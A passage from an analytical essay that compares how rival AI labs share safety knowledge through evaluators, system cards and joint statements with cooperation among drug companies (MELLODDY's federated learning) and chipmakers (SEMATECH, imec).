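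In the talks, both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to the two people, but Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have shifted by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all its safety information because some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, was commercially sensitive.

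A company can have an honest reason to protect information that the public also needs to judge its models. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. The dispute over Astra is an example, since a model's design may be one of a lab's most valuable secrets and may also affect whether people can monitor the model's reasoning.

Funding evaluators also gives labs influence over them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a lab for income may write more cautiously even if its contract lets it publish freely.

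ARC Evals may have carried ideas from one lab to another in 2023 because it had worked with both. One measure under discussion in October 2026 would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make it harder for a tester to notice that one lab had already solved the other's problem.

METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, though a rule could still keep its teams at the two companies apart. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other assessors on 16 November. He welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

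On 9 October, while these arrangements were still being developed, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had signed the chain-of-thought paper before they joined the company. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

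The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the three shared and what rules applied to it.

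METR is an evaluator, not a competitor, so the dismissals are not direct evidence about cooperation between rival labs, but they could still affect that cooperation. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who are discouraged in this way may avoid informal conversations with people outside the company and keep to projects that managers have approved. The number of joint papers might then stay the same even as potential co-authors shared less knowledge.

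### Other traces of shared knowledge

When papers become scarce, other records can still show that knowledge may have passed between labs.

| Trace | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credits in system cards | Which outside groups examined a model | A tester may have to keep one lab's methods from another |
| Acknowledgements | Who commented before publication | A competitor's employee may prefer not to appear |
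| Citations | Which public work a lab used | They miss private advice and include courtesies |
| Released code | Which methods a lab reused, and when | Labs rarely release the code that trains their main models |
| Job moves | Who could have brought unpublished know-how | They don't show what anyone passed on |

Acknowledgements and citations mostly disappear along with the papers that contain them. They help readers interpret the papers a lab still publishes, but they can't make up for the ones it withholds. Job moves don't depend on publication policy, although they become harder to trace if researchers are rarely named as authors.

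System cards are more dependable because companies publish them with new models. If a company's system card describes a test that a rival devised, the company took the rival's method seriously enough to run it. The company may have found the method in a paper, however, so readers should also check the dates of earlier publications.

The code that remains public may be a biased sample. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* found that industry papers at the five conferences had become better documented as their share declined. It suggests that companies may release code and data that no longer give them a competitive advantage, or do so to help their reputation. If so, a researcher who traced reused code would see more of the knowledge that companies value least.

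Shared evaluators are another visible link between labs. METR works with Anthropic and OpenAI, while the UK AI Security Institute has agreed to do joint research with Google DeepMind and has also tested OpenAI's Astra. A network could link each lab to the organisations that examine its models. Safety knowledge might pass indirectly between two labs through a common evaluator, but this link is much weaker than a joint project because confidentiality rules may prevent the evaluator from sharing what it learns.

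### Two exchanges without a joint research paper

OpenAI and Anthropic have cooperated at least twice in ways that would not appear in a count of joint research papers. In one case, they evaluated each other's models in 2025 and reported the results separately. Anthropic described the exercise as a pilot and posted its findings on its alignment website, so the count of safety posts on the labs' main pages didn't include them either.

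Each company could probably learn more from the evaluation than from many joint papers. Each saw how its models behaved in tests it had not designed, and could check whether its own tests had missed any problems those tests found. Anyone who read the two reports could learn much of this too. How much more the companies learned depends on their private discussions, which neither report can fully show.

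The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* suggests that the companies at least considered testing each other's models. Such negotiations may include useful exchanges about what each company can test and what it fears, but if the deal fails, outsiders may learn of the talks only from a journalist.

The second exchange did produce a jointly signed text, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026), published on 5 December 2026. Each company had been testing unreleased models and had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

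Since the companies made their discoveries separately, the statement doesn't show that either learned the mathematics from the other. They must have exchanged enough to agree on what to announce, and each at least learned that its rival had made a similar discovery, which can make a lab more confident in its own result. Both companies also committed to adopting newer cryptographic standards earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027, and outsiders can check that commitment.

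The reason for secrecy differed from that of most embargoes. A full joint paper could have helped attackers, so its absence is weak evidence of how willing the companies were to work together. A database of cooperation could include both exchanges if it recorded events as well as papers. It could also list what each lab gave the other and what it kept private, though for the cryptography work the list of private items might be the longer one for years.

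## Joint publication by rival drug companies and chipmakers

For decades, rival drug companies and rival chipmakers have worked together while keeping some of their methods from each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now. Their experience gives a rough idea of how many joint papers to expect from rivals that cooperate, and of what it takes to get them to run experiments together. The drug industry is the better guide to the number of papers, because researchers have studied its papers in more detail.

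### Why drug companies publish

A drug company can often publish how a new drug works because competitors can't sell a copy until the patent expires. In a survey published in 2000, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh asked managers of American industrial laboratories how well various methods protected their innovations. Managers in the drug industry said patents were effective for about half of their new products. In semiconductors the figure was about a quarter, and companies relied more on secrecy and on reaching the market first.

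Patents make publishing safer for a company, but they don't give it a reason to publish. Hicks (1995), in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management of the Public/Private Character*, argues that papers show outsiders that a company has tacit knowledge and build the technical reputation it needs to barter knowledge with other research organisations. A university chemist is more likely to return a call from a company whose scientists publish good work, and scientists who want to be known outside their company are more likely to take a job there.

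A good paper passes Spence's test as a signal of competence, since a company without the expertise would find it harder to write. It is a much weaker signal that the company is careful. An AI lab that publishes excellent safety research shows that it employs capable safety researchers, but it may ignore their advice.

Companies that co-author more also seem to do better research. *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1998) measured how connected drug companies were to outside science by counting papers their scientists wrote with publicly funded researchers. The better-connected companies were more productive at discovering drugs and tended to encourage their own scientists to publish. This pattern fits the idea of absorptive capacity, a company's ability to recognize and use outside knowledge.

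However, a productive laboratory may attract good co-authors, so the correlation doesn't prove that co-authorship caused the discoveries. The co-authors were also not competitors, which is a limitation of most of the evidence on drug companies' joint papers. A university biologist usually loses nothing when a drug company uses their idea, but a scientist at a rival company who shares an idea may be giving away a product.

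Companies have different reasons to publish once a drug reaches human trials. By then they usually have a patent on the compound, and doctors and regulators want evidence that it works. *Big Pharma, little science* (Rafols, Hopkins and colleagues, 2013) points out that companies use papers from this stage as marketing, sometimes to promote a drug over a competitor's. A large number of papers can therefore reflect demand from customers and regulators, which is much weaker for AI labs.

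### How often rival drug companies write together

Rafols and colleagues collected 160,841 papers that the 15 largest European and American drug companies published between 1995 and 2009. The companies published about 9% fewer papers a year by the end of the period, although their research spending rose. The share of papers with an outside collaborator grew from 62.1% in 1998 to 71.7% in 2009. Over the same years, the share with a company scientist as first author fell from 43% to 35%, so outsiders increasingly led the work.

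Both trends are less distinctive than they look. In a comparison sample from the same journals, the share of papers with more than one organisation rose from an estimated 55.0% to 66.4%, slightly more than the rise among drug companies. Papers published under the main companies' own names increased by 8%, and the overall fall came from businesses they had acquired, whose laboratories they often closed. CWTS's *The landscape of scientific publication activity by Big Pharma* extends the count to 23 companies and to 2016. It finds that their reports of clinical trials doubled while their total output declined slightly. A company can therefore publish less overall for reasons unrelated to secrecy, even while publishing more of one kind of research. Google's merger of its two AI groups in 2023 might similarly explain some of the later fall in its papers.

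Nearly all the outside collaborators were universities and other public research bodies. At most 5,115 papers, or about 3%, had authors from more than one of the 15 companies. Rafols and colleagues do not report the exact number, but this limit follows from their totals. They used full counting, so a paper from Pfizer and Merck adds one to each company's total. The 15 totals add up to 165,956, which is 5,115 more than the number of papers, and each paper by rivals adds at least one to that difference.

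The true figure for separate competitors could be a little higher, because Rafols and colleagues treated companies that merged as a single company for the whole period. A 1998 paper by Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham would count as internal work, although the two did not merge until 2000. Some joint papers also come from shared products. Bristol Myers Squibb and Pfizer agreed in 2007 to develop the blood thinner apixaban together and share the profits. Staff from both companies who sign a paper about such a drug may well have shared knowledge, but under a contract that pays both sides, not as a spillover.

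The 3% also needs adjusting for a comparison with AI labs, because each drug company had 14 possible partners in the group. If all 5,115 papers had exactly two of the companies on them, the average pair wrote about 49 papers together in 15 years, or roughly one in every 230 of a company's papers. The survey by Delaney and colleagues covered 80 safety papers from three AI labs, or about 27 each. At the drug companies' rate, the three pairs of labs would have produced about a third of one joint paper in total. "Model evaluation for extreme risks", a single joint paper, already exceeds that. By this standard, AI labs as cooperative as drug companies would still publish very few joint papers.

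Public funding does not guarantee that rivals will publish together either. The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a partnership between the European Union and the European drug industry, ran from 2008 to 2020 with a budget of more than €5.3 billion. It funded 182 projects, partly to get competitors to work on common problems. According to the Innovative Health Initiative's *Bibliometric Analysis of Ongoing Projects* (2025), these projects had produced 14,573 publications. Some 74% of the papers had authors from more than one sector, such as universities, hospitals and companies. Of those 9,754 papers, only 2,909 (29.8%) had an author from a company of any kind. In London, King's College appeared on 1,347 of the programme's publications and GlaxoSmithKline on 228.

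These figures don't measure how often rivals wrote together. A paper by two drug companies and a university counts once as a cross-sector paper, the same as a paper by one company and a university. A paper signed only by Novartis and Bayer doesn't count as cross-sector, because both companies belong to the same sector. Getting a benchmark for AI labs would require going back to the author lists and counting pairs of competing companies.

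### Ten drug companies train a shared model

In MELLODDY, an IMI project, ten rival drug companies ran an experiment together without showing each other their data. The companies were Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier. They wanted software that could better predict what a chemical compound will do in a laboratory test, so that they could avoid making and testing compounds likely to fail. Such software improves with more data, but each company had only its own.

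Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, explain that the companies treat these data as trade secrets, since patents do not yet cover most of them. The strong patents on finished drugs were therefore little help. The companies used federated learning, in which several parties train a model together while each keeps its data under its own control:

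1. Each company prepared its data on its own premises, following a common manual and using common software. It removed the names of its tests and the original chemical structures, leaving a coded description of each compound.
2. Each company calculated how the model should change to fit its own data better.
3. A central server combined the ten sets of changes without seeing any of them separately.
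4. Every company received the same updated "trunk", the part of the model that learns to represent compounds. Each kept a private "head", which used the trunk's output to predict the results of that company's own tests.

The companies repeated the last three steps throughout training.

The third step depends on secure aggregation, which hides each contribution but preserves the total. Suppose companies A, B and C want to change one number in the model by 4, 1 and −2. Each pair first agrees on a secret random number, which one company adds to its change and the other subtracts from its own. If the secrets are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 70 for B and C, company A sends 4 + 50 + 20 = 74. B sends 1 − 50 + 70 = 21, and C sends −2 − 20 − 70 = −92. The server receives three numbers that look random but add up to 3, the correct total.

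Oldenhof and colleagues report that without this precaution, someone who saw one company's changes could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether its data included a particular compound, which might reveal the company's plans. With secure aggregation, a partner might still discover that some company had tested a compound, but not which one. This protection weakens if a company joins or leaves partway through, because its rivals could compare the totals before and after. The team considered adding random noise to the results, which gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but the noise made the predictions unacceptably worse.

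Janssen led the drug companies, and Owkin, a French AI company, coordinated the project. World Pharma Today's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform* put the budget at €18.4 million. The drug companies contributed €10 million, Nvidia contributed €120,000, and public grants covered the rest. An independent party audited the platform's security, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, and the partners released some of the software they built.

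*MELLODDY* (2022), the project's main scientific paper, reports that all ten companies improved their models. The data covered more than 21 million compounds and 40,000 tests. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

The average gain was small. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a former colleague of the project's leader, gives improvements of over 4% for predicting whether a compound is active and over 2% for predicting how active it is. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the same figures and describes them as improvements in "proximity to perfection", which measures how much of the gap to a perfect score a model closes. A 4% improvement would therefore raise a company's score for predicting whether a compound is active from 0.70 out of 1 to about 0.712.

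The blog post reports that the shared model widened the range of compounds for which it could make a confident prediction by a median of 5.5%, while the review gives 12%. Even the smaller gain could be useful, since 5.5% of a million compounds is 55,000, but according to the blog post, most of the new predictions were that a compound would do nothing.

The companies gained most on safety tests and on predicting how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. One likely reason is that companies' safety tests are more alike than their tests for new treatments. Drug companies also seem more willing to share safety data openly. In eTRANSAFE, another IMI project, they shared more than 10,000 drug safety studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*. Knowing which kinds of compound damage the liver helps every company avoid failures and rarely reveals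 a company's next product to competitors. This data sharing is the best precedent for the argument that AI labs should treat safety as pre-competitive research.

MELLODDY also shows that co-authorship can be a poor guide to what companies share. Each company's model improved because of its rivals' data, so under the cost model some of their research leaked. But nobody at Bayer learned which compounds Novartis had tested. The know-how people shared was mainly about preparing data and running the platform.

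The technical paper by Oldenhof and colleagues, which has 47 authors, isn't a complete record of the partners either. It lists eight of the ten drug companies that trained the model, which gives 28 of the 45 ties between rivals. The title page also lists Pillar Biosciences, which was not a partner, and according to a footnote, one author did the work as an employee of Amgen. A careless count would miss 17 real ties and add several false ones.

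Other drug companies have since set up similar arrangements. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes TuneLab, through which Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models in return for training the models on their data. Five companies are also running a pilot with data on antibodies and other biological drugs. TuneLab resembles the barter Hicks described, except that the companies trade access to models and data instead of conversation.

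### SEMATECH and the 1984 law

American chipmakers began to share research on a large scale in the 1980s, when Japanese competitors were overtaking them in memory chips. Antitrust law was an obstacle. Congress reduced it in 1984 with the National Cooperative Research Act, which gave joint research the protections that Felstead describes. The 1993 law extended those protections to joint production.

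Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve their chipmaking. Its budget was about $200 million a year, half of it from the federal government. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. SEMATECH had its own production line in Austin, Texas, but did not design or sell chips. More than half of its roughly 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies for six months to two and a half years.

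SEMATECH's members were reluctant to share the production methods that gave them an advantage over each other, even though their engineers worked on the same machines every day, which should be ideal for passing on tacit knowledge. SEMATECH soon moved most of its effort to helping its members' equipment suppliers. Every member benefited from better equipment, and none had to reveal how they used it. Three of the founding members left in the early 1990s.

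In 1996 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow tested whether SEMATECH had changed how much its members spent on research. Membership could have raised spending by committing companies to work that also benefited their rivals, or lowered it by letting them avoid repeating each other's experiments. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies before and after 1987, and estimated that membership cut the members' total research spending by about $300 million a year. They concluded that the companies were probably sharing results and avoiding duplication.

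The companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other chipmakers in ways that affected their later spending. Members could also have spent less because they coordinated their budgets, not because they shared research. In the cooperative research model, firms that coordinate their budgets cut research when little of it leaks to rivals. The staff exchanges and the move towards common equipment make sharing the more plausible explanation. If that is right, SEMATECH was a major channel for knowledge, but much of what it produced reached members through meetings, internal reports and returning staff, so a count of joint papers would have missed most of it.

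### How chip engineers learn from rivals

Engineers can also learn from competitors without sharing a laboratory, by reading or by asking. In the 1980s Eric von Hippel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied small American steel mills and found that engineers at rival mills regularly helped each other with production problems, giving away know-how that their employers owned and expecting a favour in return. Von Hippel argued that such trading benefits a firm when the know-how is useful but not decisive. An engineer who explains how to fix a furnace does the employer little harm, and can call the other mill when something breaks.

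In a 1996 study, Melissa Appleyard surveyed semiconductor employees in the United States and Japan and found that they relied more on public sources, such as journals and conferences, than people in the steel industry did. Private contacts played a larger part in steel. Private knowledge still seems to have mattered in semiconductors, since the engineers Almeida and Kogut studied appear to have taken know-how with them when they changed jobs. But Appleyard's findings suggest that rivals in a fast-moving, secretive industry can learn a lot from each other's publications, as AI labs did with sparse autoencoders.

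In 1994, Irwin and Klenow used data on memory chips to compare how much companies learned from their own production and from their rivals'. A chipmaker's cost of making a particular chip falls by about 20% each time its total output of that chip doubles. Companies learned about three times as much from making one more chip themselves as from a competitor making one. Knowledge also spread as easily between countries as within them, so physical distance did not explain why companies learned less from rivals.

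Chipmakers' version of the position paper was the roadmap. From the early 1990s the American industry published roadmaps that listed what future chips would require, and companies in Asia and Europe joined at the end of the decade. Tables gave targets for each year, with red marking the ones that nobody yet knew how to meet. Like "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the roadmaps identified problems for researchers at rival organisations to work on. But they were much more specific, and equipment makers could plan their investments around the dates. An AI safety agenda with measurable targets and deadlines would be more useful for coordination than most of the labs' joint papers have been.

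### Joint experiments on chips

Rival chipmakers have worked together for decades at imec, a research centre founded in Leuven, Belgium, in 1984. Companies pay to join a research programme and can send employees to work in imec's laboratories. Intel, Samsung and TSMC have been partners. Under imec's usual terms, all partners in a programme may use its general results. A company co-owns some of the results its staff helped produce, and can pay for separate work that no competitor sees.

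Papers from imec, a shared research centre in Leuven, are hard to count. If a company's employee works there for a year, the title page may list imec, the employer, or imec with a footnote about the employer. Two competitors can therefore pay for the same experiment and use its results without either company's name appearing. If visiting employees from both companies sign a paper, it counts as a collaboration between rivals, although each may have worked mostly with imec's staff. A count of papers by rival chipmakers would need to treat such centres separately, and no industry total seems to be in common use.

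Rival chipmakers do publish experiments together. In 2017 researchers from IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries published *Stacked nanosheet gate-all-around transistor to enable scaling beyond FinFET*. They had built a new type of transistor in which the gate, the part that switches the current on and off, surrounds several thin sheets of silicon, so that less current leaks through when the transistor is off. Samsung and GlobalFoundries competed to make chips for other companies. The design was a candidate for their future products, so they were sharing something far more valuable than a list of open problems.

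Samsung and GlobalFoundries had the same co-authorship tie to IBM, but only Samsung went on to produce chips with this type of transistor, starting in 2022. GlobalFoundries had stopped developing the most advanced chips in 2018, a year after the paper, because of the cost. Samsung also had its own research programme, so its success can't all be due to the joint work.

In 2023 GlobalFoundries sued IBM, alleging that IBM had passed trade secrets from their joint research to Intel and to Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker. IBM denied the allegation, and the companies settled in January 2025. Lawyers at an AI lab might worry that a joint experiment could lead to a similar dispute, even when antitrust law allows the experiment. The more know-how two companies share, the more they may have to fight over when one of them finds another partner.

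### How AI labs compare

| | Drug companies | Chipmakers | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent protection | Strong for finished drugs, weak for early data | Moderate | Weak for most training and testing methods |
| Shared facilities | Joint platforms such as MELLODDY | SEMATECH and imec | None on a similar scale |
| Legal cover in the United States | The 1984 law, extended in 1993 | The same | The same for joint research, but probably not for a joint pause |
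| Neutral convener | IMI | SEMATECH and imec | Frontier Model Forum, outside testers and government institutes |
| Share of joint papers that report experiments | No overall count | No overall count | 2 of 8 prominent papers, 2016–2025 |

Two of the eight AI papers include experiments. They are the 2017 study of human preferences and its 2018 sequel, both published jointly by OpenAI and DeepMind. The other six are position papers, but a list of famous papers probably understates the share that include experiments.

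Patents protect AI methods weakly, so labs understandably write few joint papers about methods that also improve their products. If OpenAI explains a better training technique to Google, it can't stop Google from using it. Weak patents are less of a reason for the lack of joint work on safety tests, since labs don't sell those tests. The partners in MELLODDY benefited from each other's unpatented trade secrets without disclosing them.

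AI labs run few joint experiments partly because they have no shared laboratory. Chipmakers share facilities partly because the equipment is extremely expensive and one production line can serve several companies' research. AI labs also spend enormous sums on computing power, but each can use all the chips it buys for its own models, so it gains little by sharing them. But many safety experiments need far less computing power than training a model, and two labs could run those with access to each other's models and a few months of staff time.

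The law that helped fourteen competitors run a production line together at SEMATECH also covers American AI labs, so the lack of such a law can't explain a low count of joint papers. The labs may still be wary after the lawsuit of September 2026, although that case is not about shared tests.

Labs also have neutral organisations to bring them together, but they seem to lack one with a budget, a building and staff on loan from every member. IMI could attract companies by paying part of the cost, but that would matter less to a lab that spends billions of dollars a year. A government that wanted joint safety experiments might have more success offering something labs can't easily buy, such as classified information about attacks on their models.

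Labs could also keep their data secret and still cooperate more than they have publicly. Each lab has private records of people trying to misuse its models, much as each drug company has private records of toxic compounds. Labs could use federated learning to train a shared detector of such attempts without handing over their users' conversations. They would have to solve the privacy problems that MELLODDY faced, and an attacker might learn something from the finished detector. But ten drug companies reached such an agreement over some of their most closely guarded data and published the results together.
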